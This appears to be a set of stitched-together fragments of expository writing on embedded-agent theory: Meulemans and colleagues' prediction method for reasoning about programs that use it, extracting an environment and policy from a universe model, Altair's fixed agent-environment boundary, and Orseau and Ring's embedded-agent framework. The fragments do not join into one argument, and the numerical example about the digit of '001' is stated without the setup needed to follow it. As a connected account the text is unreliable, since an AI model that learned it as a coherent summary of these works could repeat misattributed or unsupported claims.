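The agent's predictions converge to the truth if the real universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents of the same kind. Adding one agent's policy to another's list of hypotheses can change the second agent's best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a prediction method that can be used to reason consistently about programs that also use it.

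The division between policy and environment returns when the agent has to choose an action. A universe only predicts what the agent will do, so Meulemans and colleagues extract the part that predicts percepts from histories and actions, and treat it as an environment. They then replace the self-model with a policy π and look for the one that earns the most discounted reward in that environment. This π is again a map, possibly stochastic, from histories to actions. The histories contain only actions and percepts, so a change to the agent's code appears in them only through its effects.

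### Keeping the boundary

Altair acknowledges that the fixed boundary is a simplification. It suits his question because we can only ask how well a policy performs across many environments if the policy stays the same in all of them. Without the boundary, we would first have to decide which part of each world was the agent.

The simplification causes little error when the environment rarely interferes with the program. If the last digit of 001 changes with probability p, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − p/2, while in the finite model it always succeeds. The error is 10 percentage points for p = 0.2 and negligible for p = 0.000001.

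Orseau and Ring concede that for AI systems with narrow tasks, their embedded-agent framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.
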